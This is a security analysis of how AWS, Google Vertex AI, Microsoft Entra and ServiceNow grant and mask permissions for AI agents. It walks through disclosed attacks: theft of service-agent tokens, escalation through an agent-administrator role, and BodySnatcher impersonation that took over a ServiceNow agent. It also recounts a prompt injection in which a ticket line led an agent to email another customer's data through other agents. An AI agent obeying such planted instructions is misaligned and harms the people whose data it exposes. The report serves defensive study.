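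Reductions like the one in 2021 seem rare, however. The AgentCore log contains none, and the support policy's list mentions one in more than four years. The managed policy for AWS DevOps Agent, an AI agent for running and repairing software systems, has also mostly grown. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, found that AWS had updated it twice within a week, on 26 June and 2 July, and had only added permissions since version 7. The additions covered new services, including data exports for billing and AWS's detailed cost reports. Giving an agent access to a company's cost data changes the risk it poses, and AWS made that decision instead of the company.

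JupiterOne advises against AWS managed policies in general, because a customer cannot predict its own security when a policy can change at any time. It notes that AWS can also remove a permission that a program relies on. AWS agrees with much of this for production, since it recommends that customers copy the relevant parts of BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess into their own policy. But such a copy would also miss AWS's later corrections.

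For policies that the customer attaches, a permissions boundary is a better compromise, since it blocks permissions that AWS adds but lets removals take effect. The boundary has to list individual actions, because one that allows "bedrock-agentcore:*" would also allow every new AgentCore action. AWS already numbers each version of a managed policy, so it could also build this compromise into the product by holding back a new version's additions until the customer approves them.

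Automatic updates are hardest to justify for service-linked roles, even though AWS has the most practical need for them there because its services stop working without the right permissions. Customers can replace or cap a managed policy, but with a service-linked role they can only decline the feature or, if AWS allows it, delete the role and lose the service. A short delay between announcing a new permission and activating it would at least give them time to make that choice.

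## Google Vertex AI: agents running under a Google-managed identity

AWS lets only its own services use a service-linked role. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, a customer's code can run under an identity that Google manages. By default, this is how agents run on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts them. (Google now calls the two products Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Agent Runtime.)

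### Google's roles and the customer's

Google Cloud has basic, predefined and custom roles. Basic roles, such as Owner and Editor, cover almost all of its services. A predefined role covers a specific service, and Google says it updates these roles automatically, for example when it adds a feature. A custom role changes only when the customer edits it.

Customers cannot always copy a predefined role in full, because Google bars some permissions from custom roles. Google advises customers who copy a role to keep checking the original for changes, and its console records the original's name in the copy's description.

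Customers can follow Google Cloud's permissions change log as a feed. For some changes, Google also emails customers a list of their affected projects and suggests a custom role or deny policy for those who do not want the new permissions. This is more helpful than PostgreSQL's release notes, where each company must work out which of its accounts a change affects.

### Service agents

A service agent is a service identity that Google creates so one of its products can work with a customer's resources. Cloud Run, for example, can start a program when a message arrives, so it needs access to the customer's message topics.

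Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects. It often gives service agents a role on a project but creates them outside it, so they do not appear in the project's list of service accounts (identities for programs). The console's main permissions page shows them only if an administrator ticks a box labelled "Include Google-provided role grants". The audit log does record the grants.

Agents on Agent Engine run by default as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google automatically grants this identity a predefined role of the same name on the customer's project. Google therefore creates the principal, defines and assigns its role, and can change that role later.

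Customers still have more control over a Google service agent than over an AWS service-linked role. They can grant it extra roles and restrict it with a deny policy, which blocks the listed permissions regardless of which roles a principal holds. Google advises customers to exempt service agents from broad deny rules because a service may fail without its permissions, but it leaves that decision to them. AWS builds the exemption for service-linked roles into its caps.

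### What the default identity could reach

Google Cloud's *Workload Manager service agents* describes the roles Google gives service agents as containing the minimum permissions they need. But the Reasoning Engine Service Agent had far more permissions than most agents would use. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News covered in March 2026, describes an agent that the researchers built with Google's Agent Development Kit and deployed on Agent Engine. One of the agent's tools requested the service agent's access token from the metadata service, an internal address where programs on Google's machines get their credentials. The token let the researchers act as the service agent.

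Four of its permissions concerned Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| storage.buckets.list | Listing the buckets in a project |
| storage.buckets.get | Reading a bucket's settings |
| storage.objects.list | Listing the files in a bucket |
| storage.objects.get | Reading the files |

The researchers could read every file in every bucket in the project because Google had granted the agent's permissions on the whole project. The permission to read files is the counterpart of S3:GetObject, which AWS briefly gave its support role in 2021. If a company kept payroll files in the same project as its support agent, the agent's identity could read them, although nobody at the company had granted that access.

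The token also worked in two kinds of project that belong to Google:

| Project | Who manages it, and what for | What the token opened |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's project | The customer, for its own data and services | All files in Cloud Storage |
| Tenant project | Google, to run one customer's deployed agent | Buckets containing the agent's deployment files |
| Producer project | Google, to host Vertex AI itself | Restricted repositories of container images, including the core of the Reasoning Engine |

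Ordinary customer accounts could not open the restricted repositories, so the access came from the service agent's identity. The token also let the researchers list other restricted images they had not known about. One deployment file named an internal Google bucket, but the token did not grant access to that bucket.

The separation between vendor and customer failed in both directions. Google had given the service agent access to Google's own repositories, presumably so the service could fetch the images it needed. Customer code that obtained the service agent's credentials gained the same access. Google had also chosen the default role, which determined how much of the customer's data an attacker could read through a hijacked agent. A company that wrote careful custom roles for all its staff could still deploy an agent that could read every file.

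OpenSSH avoids the first problem by never giving its child process the server's private key. On Agent Engine, the agent's code could get the service agent's credential and use it for anything the service agent was allowed to do.

Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so the study shows what such an agent could do but doesn't show how easily an attacker could take over a legitimate one. A customer might unknowingly deploy a malicious agent by reusing one that a stranger had published. A hostile ticket could make the support agent fetch the credentials only if one of the agent's tools could run code or send arbitrary requests.

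The risk to other customers also seems limited. If the service agent could have altered Google's production images, an attacker might have planted code in every customer's agents. Google told Unit 42 that it has controls to prevent such changes and that nobody can override them. Unit 42 also found the agent's code stored as a pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program loads it. Someone who could change that file might gain lasting access to the agent, but Unit 42 did not test this.

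### Access-token scopes

An access token's OAuth scopes limit which Google services it works with. These scopes are unrelated to the scope of a role assignment. A request succeeds only if the token's scopes cover the service and the identity has permission for the action.

On Agent Engine, the default scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. Accessing data in these Google Workspace services also required permissions that the service agent lacked by default, which Unit 42 called an effective boundary. However, the wide scopes left permissions as the only barrier. If an administrator later gave the service agent access to Workspace data, the token's scopes would not stop a hijacked agent from using that access.

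### XM Cyber's findings and Google's reply

The security company XM Cyber had already published two related findings in January 2026. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) showed how a user with few permissions could obtain a service agent's credentials and turn it into a confused deputy.

On Agent Engine, an attacker with permission to update an agent could put their own code in one of its tools. When anyone next used the tool, the code ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent and could fetch that account's token. With the token, the attacker could read chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the files in Cloud Storage, none of which the update permission covers. Google's deployment tool uploads new code through a storage bucket, but it accepted a public bucket from any account, so the attacker did not need storage permissions in the victim's project.

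The other finding concerned Ray on Vertex AI, which runs large machine-learning jobs on a cluster of machines. A user with permission only to list clusters and view their details could open a command line as root on the cluster's main machine through a link in Google's console. The user could then take the Custom Code Service Agent's token and use it to read and write files in Cloud Storage and data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Both permissions are in the Vertex AI Viewer role, which an auditor reading its definition would have judged to be read-only.

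In the Ray case, the Custom Code Service Agent's role included permission to obtain access tokens for service accounts, which could have given an attacker access to other identities. Shparaga and Hasson tested the stolen token and found that its scopes blocked such operations.

Google replied that the services were "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether they needed a fix. Anyone who can change a program's code can usually do whatever the program can do, which is a defence of Agent Engine but does not explain why the default identity needed to read every file in the project. The defence is even weaker for Ray, because an administrator who assigns a Viewer role does not expect its holder to run commands as root. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to restrict the permission to update agents and to review who holds the Viewer role.

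### A service account supplied by the customer

Google responded to Unit 42 mainly with documentation and advice. It explained more fully which resources and accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* said Google had addressed the issue by revising its documentation. Google also changed how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents. Unit 42 warned that its original code might no longer work as a result, but did not claim that the change protected the credentials. Neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek mentions Google removing the storage permissions from the default role.

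To supply its own account, a customer creates a service account, grants it roles and specifies it when deploying the agent. The support agent's account could have access to the tickets but not to Cloud Storage. The developer who deploys the agent also needs the Service Account User role on that account, so administrators can control who deploys agents under it.

The customer owns this account, but Google may define its roles. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* advises that the account will probably need the Agent Platform User role, a predefined role that Google can add permissions to. Developers need the same role to use Agent Runtime, so it probably allows more than an agent needs to answer tickets. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* acknowledges that predefined roles often contain more permissions than customers need and recommends custom roles instead.

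### An identity for each agent

Google now recommends a newer option, agent identity, which gives every agent its own principal. According to Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine*, from November 2025, organisations that restricted which domains could receive permissions had to relax that policy or write a new rule to use agent identity. By September 2026, the only limitation Google listed concerned some older storage roles.

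An agent identity starts with two predefined roles. Agent Default Access covers basic logging and calls to AI models, and Agent Context Editor covers the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Judging by Google's descriptions, neither role lets the agent read the customer's files.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that Google also ties each token to the agent's runtime with a certificate, so a stolen token does not work elsewhere. This would not stop an attacker from sending requests from inside the agent. A developer can turn the protection off when creating the agent, but Google strongly discourages this.

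Google recommends additional roles, including Express User, which covers running models and using sessions and memory. Google's sample commands assign this role to every agent in a project at once. If Express User covers all the project's sessions and memories, assigning it would remove the limit set by Agent Context Editor.

Customers can limit an agent identity with a deny policy or with a principal access boundary, which confines the agent to certain resources, such as one folder of projects. Unlike an AWS permissions boundary, neither lists the actions a principal may take. If Google added "export tickets" to the support agent's role, a principal access boundary that includes the tickets project would not block the export, and neither would a deny policy that did not name that permission.

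According to a comment, Google's sample deny policy prevents agents from creating or deleting buckets, but the permissions it denies are for deleting buckets and creating roles. An agent whose role allowed it to create buckets could still do so.

### The present default

Developers can now choose between three identities for an agent:

| | Default service agent | Customer's service account | Agent identity |
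|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Google | The customer | Google |
| Who assigns its first roles | Google | The customer | Google |
| Who defines those roles | Google | Google or the customer | Google |
| Do agents share it? | Yes | Yes, unless the customer creates one for each | No |
| What the developer must do | Nothing | Name the account at deployment | Change a setting at deployment |

In August 2026, Google Cloud still listed the Reasoning Engine Service Agent as the default, but recommended using agent identity instead. A developer who accepts the defaults therefore gets the broad, shared identity that both research teams exploited, unless Google has since narrowed its role.

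Switching existing agents to agent identity would break any that read files through the service agent, just as some applications broke when Oracle removed privileges from its CONNECT role. Google could still make agent identity the default for new agents only, much as Kubernetes once removed a permission only from new clusters. Meanwhile, customers can check each deployed agent's identity in the console's list and redeploy any that still use the service agent.

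## Microsoft Entra: an agent administrator role with too wide a reach

Microsoft gives AI agents their own identities in Entra ID, its directory service, and supplies a role for the people who manage them. Until April 2026, Entra let holders of this role take over programs unrelated to agents, even though the role's list of permissions looked reasonable and did not include this ability. On Vertex AI, by contrast, the default role listed more permissions than most agents needed.

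### Applications, service principals and agents

Each organisation that uses Entra has a tenant, which is its own directory of users, groups and programs. When a developer registers a program, Entra creates two objects. The application object defines the program and its settings. The service principal is the program's identity in the tenant. It logs in and holds roles and permissions. If other organisations use the same program, each of their tenants gets its own service principal.

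A company's payroll program, for example, might have a service principal with access to salary records. Anyone who can add a credential, such as a password or certificate, to that service principal can log in as the payroll program.

Microsoft built its agent identities on these older objects. Microsoft describes four new kinds:

| Object | Purpose | Closest older object |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A template for one type of agent, including permissions that its agents can inherit | Application object |
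| Blueprint principal | A record that a tenant has added the blueprint | Service principal |
| Agent identity | The identity that an agent normally logs in with | Service principal |
| Agent user | An optional account for work that requires a user account | User |

Customers do not always create the blueprint and the agent identities themselves. Microsoft says that Foundry, one of its platforms for building agents, creates them for the customer.

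An agent identity has no credential of its own. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint logs in with its credential and obtains a token for one of its agents, and the agent exchanges that token for access to a service. If a company runs fifty support agents from one blueprint, someone who stole the blueprint's credential could act as any of them.

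An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows it and an administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint principal. When a software supplier owns the blueprint and a customer grants the permission, this resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys, except that the supplier also keeps the blueprint's credential. Compass Security found that the supplier can use this credential to create new agent identities in the customer's tenant, which inherit whatever the customer has already granted. Inherited permissions do not appear on the agent identity, so an auditor also has to check the blueprint and its principal.

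### What customers can define

Entra's roles govern the directory, while separate Azure roles govern resources such as storage and virtual machines. Microsoft writes Entra's built-in roles, and customers cannot edit them. Customers with a paid licence can write custom roles by choosing from a preset list of permissions, the same ones Microsoft uses in the built-in roles.

A customer cannot remove permissions from a built-in role but can sometimes limit its assignment. An administrator can restrict the assignment to a single application or one part of the organisation or, with a more expensive licence, to a limited time.

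Microsoft created two roles for managing agent identities. Agent ID Administrator covers all four kinds of agent object, and Agent ID Developer lets its holder create blueprints. Agent ID Administrator appeared in November 2025. Its description was about agents, but its permissions were for reviewing access and managing groups, according to Topedia's *New Microsoft Entra ID admin roles for SharePoint and Copilot Agent Administrators* (2025). Microsoft later listed permissions that matched the description. They let the holder create, change and delete agent objects and choose their owners, along with minor rights such as reading logs and opening support tickets.

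### How the role reached other programs

*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026), by the identity security company Silverfort, showed that a user with only this role could become the owner of any application's service principal. As owner, the user could add a credential and log in as that application. In a demonstration, Silverfort's researchers took over a service principal that held Global Administrator, Entra's most powerful role.

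The role's published definition did not permit this. Microsoft lists separate permissions for changing the owners and credentials of ordinary service principals, which the older Application Administrator role has and Agent ID Administrator lacked. An auditor who compared the two roles' permissions would have concluded that an agent administrator could not change the payroll program's owners or credentials.

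Silverfort suggested a cause, which it inferred from Entra's behaviour. Agent identities are a subtype of service principal. The role permits changing the owners of agent identities, and the researchers think that Entra applied this permission to the parent type. On that account, the check and its correct version differ in one condition:

- **What Entra apparently tested:** the role may change the owners of agent identities, and the target is a service principal.
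- **What it should have tested:** the role may change the owners of agent identities, and the target is an agent identity.

For a company with a support agent and a payroll program, the two versions give these results:

| Target of the change | Apparent test | Correct test |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent's identity | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payroll program's service principal | Allowed | Refused |
| Payroll program's application object | Refused | Refused |

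The last row matches the researchers' finding that Entra would not let them become owners of application objects. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. Blueprints are built on application objects in much the same way, and the role could also change the owners of blueprints, but Entra kept those two types separate. Building a new type on an old one therefore doesn't have to make permissions for the new type apply to the old one, but it makes that mistake easy to miss, as Android's mixing of system and custom permissions had already shown.

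Compass Security also tested the reverse case after the fix and found that the older Application Administrator role could not control agent objects.

### Discovery, repair and exposure

Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March. By 4 April Silverfort could no longer reproduce it, and on 9 April Microsoft confirmed that the fix had reached every customer. According to The Hacker News, an agent administrator who tries to change the owner of an ordinary service principal now gets a "Forbidden" error.

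Silverfort checked its own customers' tenants for targets worth taking over. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had over 100.

These figures describe potential targets and the spread of agents, not how many companies were exposed. An attacker also needed an account with the Agent ID Administrator role, which Silverfort said was not yet widely used. The risk would have grown as more companies assigned the role. Silverfort's customers may also differ from other companies, since they chose to buy identity security software. Silverfort did not report any attacks that used the flaw.

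### A missing label and incomplete lists

Microsoft labels its more powerful roles "privileged" to warn administrators before they assign them. Its documentation gave Agent ID Administrator this label, but the Entra interface, where administrators normally assign the role, did not show it. Silverfort argued that administrators might therefore assign the role with less scrutiny, though its researchers did not measure whether anyone had been misled. Microsoft agreed to correct the interface.

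A correct label would not have revealed the flaw, though it might have reduced the number of people given the role. Microsoft warns that an Application Administrator can impersonate applications and so gain more power than the role itself provides. Until the April fix, an Agent ID Administrator could do the same.

The permission list for Agent ID Developer was also misleading. Until June 2026, it contained only the permission to read basic properties of service principals, although the description above it said that holders could create blueprints. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), part of a site that tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, records that Microsoft added the missing permission. An auditor who relied on the earlier list would have thought the role was read-only.

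That mistake could matter because whoever creates a blueprint this way becomes its owner, and Compass Security found that an owner can add credentials to the blueprint. Microsoft treats ownership as separate from roles, so a list of role assignments does not show everyone who can log in as an agent. Each agent also has a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose but has no technical control over it.

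### What customers could have done

Customers could choose who held the role. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* recommends Agent ID Administrator for managing agents, so that companies do not use Global Administrator for routine work. It also recommends temporary assignments that require approval, and quarterly reviews. If a customer followed this advice, few people would have held the role at any one time, but each of them could still have taken over the payroll program.

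Customers could also watch the audit log for new owners and credentials. Silverfort noted that these entries look like ordinary administration unless someone compares the user's role with the type of object changed. Entra had no built-in warning for actions that exceeded a role's documented limits.

Copying the built-in role into a custom one would probably not have helped. Custom roles use the same permissions, so if Entra applied a permission too widely in the built-in role, it would presumably have done the same in the copy. A custom role that left out the permission to change owners might have been safe, if Microsoft's preset list included the other agent permissions. Monitoring the role's definition for changes, as some AWS customers do with managed policies, would not have revealed the problem either, because the fault was in how Entra checked the permission.

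Limiting the damage was more practical. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) advises customers to restrict an agent by resource, data and operation together, and to require extra approval for actions such as deleting and exporting. The same approach would help with other programs. If the payroll program could only read salary records, an attacker who took it over would get those records but not control of the tenant.

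Only Microsoft could correct the check, and it did so for every customer without requiring them to act. Jacob Warner, director of IT at the company Xcape, criticized the fix as "silent" in SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* and said that security teams now had to search their old logs for improper changes of owner. His advice was sound, because blocking new changes would presumably not remove an owner or credential that somebody had added in March.

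Microsoft's log of role changes has an entry for Agent ID Administrator in June 2026 but none for the April fix. This may be because the log covers changes to role definitions, and the fix did not require changing the definition. The fix still reduced the role's actual reach, and a short notice would have let customers know which dates to check.

### Roles and permissions closed to agents

Agent ID Administrator is a role for people, despite SC Media's headline. Microsoft's published list of Entra roles that an agent can hold excludes it, along with Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Microsoft argues that such roles are designed for humans who act with careful intent, whereas an agent might unexpectedly delete users or change security settings.

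Agents cannot hold custom Entra roles either. A customer that wants an agent to work on the directory must therefore assign it a Microsoft-defined role or grant it individual permissions through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Entra and Microsoft 365. Microsoft also blocks some Graph permissions for agents, including the one for full control of all user accounts, and administrators cannot override the block.

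Entra blocks specific Graph permissions and allows the rest, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, most of which may be harmless. Compass Security classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous. Entra blocked Application.ReadWrite.All, for example, but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets its holder add credentials to applications. Compass Security found no restrictions on Azure roles, so an agent could be the Owner of a company's Azure resources.

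A list of the Entra roles that agents may hold is the safer method, but it protects customers only as long as those roles stay narrow. Microsoft describes the allowed roles as "lower privileged roles", yet they include Exchange Administrator, which lets its holder manage a company's email system, and AI Administrator, which Microsoft labels privileged.

The AI Administrator role originally covered services such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft's *MC1245636* (2026), a notice to customers dated 6 March, announced that holders of the role would also be able to create, change and delete agents, manage agents' credentials, and approve many of the permissions that apps and agents request across the tenant. The change was due to reach all customers by the end of the month. Customers who did not want it had to remove the role from its holders, who then also lost control of Copilot.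 Any agent that held the role would presumably have gained power over other agents' credentials.

The notice gave customers little time, and Microsoft updated the reference documentation even later. Entra Diff shows that Microsoft added the management of agent users to the role's description in April, then withdrew it on 29 April for further discussion with its engineers and deleted the matching entry from its log. The full description appeared only in June, according to Entra Diff's *Ai Administrator* (2026). An administrator reading the reference page in May would have found nothing about agents' credentials, although the March notice had announced that holders of the role could manage them.

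## ServiceNow: limits on the roles an agent inherits

Entra gives each agent its own identity. On ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, an agent normally runs under the identity of whoever invokes it. A manager may hold many roles unrelated to the agent's task, so it matters how many of them the agent inherits.

### Roles that customers can only switch off

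Each customer has its own installation of the platform, called an instance, which comes with dozens of vendor roles. According to ServiceNow's *System roles*, administrators can deactivate these roles but cannot modify or rename them. Customers can also create their own roles. ServiceNow reserves one role, maint, for itself.

On ServiceNow, a role's permissions are spread across access control lists (ACLs), each of which protects a resource, such as a record or page, and lists the roles that can use it. To find out everything a role allows, an auditor has to search the ACLs that list it. Roles can also contain other roles. For example, the itil role, for help-desk technicians, includes template_editor.

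Role names can also be misleading. ServiceNow warns that granting the import_scheduler role is equivalent to granting admin, because its holder can run scripts with administrator-level privileges, even though the name suggests a minor role for scheduling data imports.

### Three controls on an agent

Every agent has an ACL that determines who can invoke it. The administrator can open the agent to users with at least one of the roles they specify, to any logged-in user, or to the public. The ACL doesn't limit what the agent does once it is running, although ServiceNow warns that people often assume it does.

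The agent's user identity determines whose permissions it uses. By default, the agent is a "dynamic user" and runs as whoever invoked it. It can instead be an "AI user", which runs under a separate account with fixed roles.

Role masking applies only to dynamic users. An administrator lists approved roles, and the agent runs with only the listed roles that the user also holds. The mask therefore caps the agent's access by role rather than by permission. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says role masking was released in December 2025. ServiceNow calls it role filtering in some of its newer documentation.

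### From workflow to agent to tool

An agentic workflow coordinates one or more agents, which call tools. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes six steps, an ACL check followed by a mask at each of the three layers. If everything runs as a dynamic user, the steps work like this:

| Layer | Roles that must satisfy the ACL | Roles that remain after the mask |
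|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The invoking user's roles | Those also on the workflow's list |
| Agent | The roles left by the workflow | Those also on the agent's list |
| Tool | The roles left by the agent | Those also on the tool's list |

Only one kind of tool, the skill (a reusable generative AI function), can have a mask. If U is the set of the user's roles and the three masks are W, A and S, a skill runs with:

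R = U ∩ W ∩ A ∩ S

Each mask can remove roles but not add them. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* states that approving a role has no effect if the user doesn't hold it.

Suppose a team leader invokes the support agent directly. She holds four roles: itil, knowledge, report_scheduler and user_admin. The agent's mask allows itil and knowledge. Its tools work on records and have no ACLs of their own, so the ACLs on the records decide whether each call succeeds:

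| Tool call | Role needed | Does she hold it? | Does the mask allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a ticket | itil | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Edit a help article | knowledge | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Schedule an emailed report of tickets | report_scheduler | Yes | No | Fails |
| Create a user account | user_admin | Yes | No | Fails |
| Delete a ticket | itil_admin, with itil | No | No | Fails |

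She could still schedule the report herself. If a ticket contained hidden instructions to email the queue to a stranger, the agent could not use her role to do it. If she reached the agent through a workflow whose mask allowed only itil, the agent would also lose the ability to edit help articles.

Access is stricter for tools with their own ACLs, such as skills and flows. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that the user must satisfy the ACL of every component assigned to the agent, including any that the task does not need. One skill reserved for HR staff could therefore stop the support agent from running for everyone else. An administrator might respond by approving more roles than the agent needs, though removing the skill would be safer.

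### Agents with a fixed identity

An agent that runs as an AI user has all of that account's roles, and the agent's administrator cannot configure a mask to limit them. ServiceNow reasons that the customer chooses the account's roles for that agent, so none should need filtering out. This holds if each agent has its own account with few roles, but an account that several agents share will tend to have too many roles.

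ServiceNow presents the AI user as a way to complete tasks that the requester lacks permission to do. This makes the agent a potential confused deputy. If the support agent's account held user_admin, an employee with no roles could ask it to create an account, and the ACL on the agent would be the only one of the three controls that depended on who was asking.

A fixed identity's roles also replace any roles left by an earlier mask. If a workflow reduces the user's roles to itil and then calls an agent that runs as an AI user, that agent has all the roles of its own account. An auditor who reads only the workflow's mask would miss this. Later masks still apply, so if the agent calls a skill with a mask, the skill gets only the account roles that the mask allows.

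### When ServiceNow changes an approved role

If ServiceNow adds the itil role to another table's ACL, an agent whose mask allows itil can use that table whenever its user holds the role, even though nobody has edited the mask.

ServiceNow extends existing roles by adding new ones to them. *Configure an agentic workflow* describes new roles for reading and writing a table of advice on fixing security vulnerabilities, which the existing vulnerability administrator and analyst roles inherit automatically. The masking documentation doesn't make clear whether approving a role also approves the roles it contains. If approval doesn't cover contained roles, a customer would have to approve each new one, which would be a useful check on these additions.

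A customer can protect a table even if its roles change by writing a "Deny Unless" ACL, which no other ACL can override. Administrators have to write it outside AI Agent Studio, the tool for configuring agents. The ACL would restrict people who use the table as well as agents.

ServiceNow also supplies part of some masks. Its *Role masking for AI agents* describes an agent that comes with a minimum set of approved roles, to which each of the customer's business units can add its own. Each addition is a separate record, so one team can remove its roles without affecting another's. This also keeps each owner's contribution visible, as labelled roles do in Kubernetes. But all the teams share the agent. If the HR department approves an HR role, the agent inherits it from an HR manager even when the manager asks about an ordinary ticket. Help-desk staff without that role get no extra access.

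### Supplied agents and default settings

ServiceNow's AI applications, sold as Now Assist, install agents and workflows with predefined roles that the customer's settings must include. In ServiceNow's product for managing security exposure, the agents are active from the start and customers cannot edit them. Customers can change a workflow there only by duplicating it.

ServiceNow's *Duplicate an AI agent* warns that a duplicated agent uses the same tools as the original, and that changing a tool in the copy changes it in the original too. A customer who wants a narrower tool for the copy has to add a new one.

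Several defaults depend on when the customer joined or on settings that are easy to overlook:

| Setting | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without its own ACL | Nobody can invoke it | Instances upgraded from before the 2026 "Australia" release keep the older, permissive rule unless an administrator opts in |
| User identity | Dynamic user | The administrator can choose an AI user |
| Role masking | Required for dynamic users | An administrator with elevated access can tick "allow all roles" for one agent |

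ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* advises against using the "allow all roles" override. A system-wide switch can also turn role masking off. According to *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, the switch is on by default but falls back to off if the setting is missing, and administrators should check that the setting exists. Without it, agents inherit every role their users hold, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults.

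### BodySnatcher

In October 2025, before masking existed, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could impersonate any ServiceNow user by supplying that person's email address. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

The flaw began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Customers can connect it to services such as Slack so employees can file tickets without logging in to ServiceNow. Each connection has a provider, a record that sets how ServiceNow authenticates the outside service and matches a message's sender to an account. When ServiceNow extended the chatbot to AI agents, it supplied new providers that used the same secret on every customer's instance and linked senders to accounts by email address alone, without a second login factor.

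With only these weaknesses, Costello considered the risk relatively small. An attacker could send a message to a company's support staff in a colleague's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. Two further design choices made the flaw critical:

| ServiceNow's choice | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|
| One secret for all customers | Access to the chatbot interface of any instance where the providers were active |
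| Account linking by email address | The identity of any user, including an administrator |
| An internal chatbot routine that could start any active agent | Agents that the customer had not deployed to any chat channel |
| A ready-made agent that could create records in any table | A new account with the admin role |

The ready-made agent was called the Record management AI agent. Because ServiceNow supplied it, it had the same identifier on every instance, so an attacker did not need to look for a suitable agent. In his demonstration, acting as an administrator, Costello instructed the agent to create an account and make that account an administrator.

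The agent's tool ran in supervised mode, which required confirmation before each action. Costello never saw the confirmation requests, but he could answer them by sending approvals to the same conversation. Chen recommends supervised mode to ensure human oversight of sensitive actions, but it does so only if the platform verifies who is answering. An approval request sent to the administrator through a separate login would have exposed the attack.

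### Repair and evidence of exploitation

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed customers the same day. It replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record management agent. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 12 January 2026.

| Application | Affected versions, according to AppOmni | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17; 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18; 5.2.19 |
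| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1; 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2; 4.0.4 |

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists 5.0.26 as the first affected version of the agents application and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni told cloud customers that they did not need to act, but The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) reported that the October update reached most, but not all, hosted instances. ServiceNow gave separate updates to hosted customers with unusual configurations and to customers running their own servers.

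Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as saying it knew of no exploitation against customers' instances, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none in January 2026. These statements are reassuring but do not rule out exploitation, because the platform treated an attacker's requests as those of the impersonated user. The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) describes attacks involving a different flaw, CVE-2026-6875. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that those attacks involved instances it hosts.

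ServiceNow's fix did not cover similar providers or agents that customers had written. AppOmni advises customers to require a second login factor for account linking. It warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the linking script must also perform the check. It also recommends disabling unused agents. AppOmni sells a product for securing ServiceNow agents, but customers can take these measures without it.

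### Would a mask have helped?

When the user is genuine, an agent gets a role only if the user holds it and the mask allows it. An attacker who can impersonate anyone will choose a user who holds every role the mask allows, so the agent gets all of those roles. The mask is then the only check left, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys.

That one key could still have limited the damage. If the Record management agent's mask had allowed only itil, the agent presumably could not have created an administrator. But an agent designed to create records in any table needs broad roles, and a mask that included admin would not have prevented this. An agent running as an AI user would have had no mask.

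Even a short list of ordinary roles may allow more than it seems to. *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*, Head Topics' Japanese summary of research that the security company Varonis published in November 2026, reports that a user with the itil and template_editor roles could hide a script in a ticket template. When an administrator applied the template, the script could steal the administrator's session. Since itil includes template_editor by default, ordinary help-desk staff would have held both roles. ServiceNow has fixed how the platform evaluates these scripts and reported no evidence of exploitation. According to the summary, templates can still read much of the data available to whoever applies them, which ServiceNow considers intentional. An administrator who approved itil for a support agent would have had little reason to suspect that the role allowed any of this.

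A mask's effect also depends on each tool's code. Chen advises customers who write script tools to use GlideRecordSecure, a version of ServiceNow's database query function that applies ACLs. A script that uses the ordinary version could return records that the agent's roles do not cover.

Masking is better suited to attacks in which a genuine user's agent reads malicious text. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test in which Costello added a line to a support ticket telling any AI agent that read it to email him data from somebody else's ticket. An agent meant for a simple task such as sorting tickets followed the instruction and recruited other agents that could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It revised its documentation and warned customers by email. Costello argued that customers should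 have to turn on communication between agents, but ServiceNow left it on by default.

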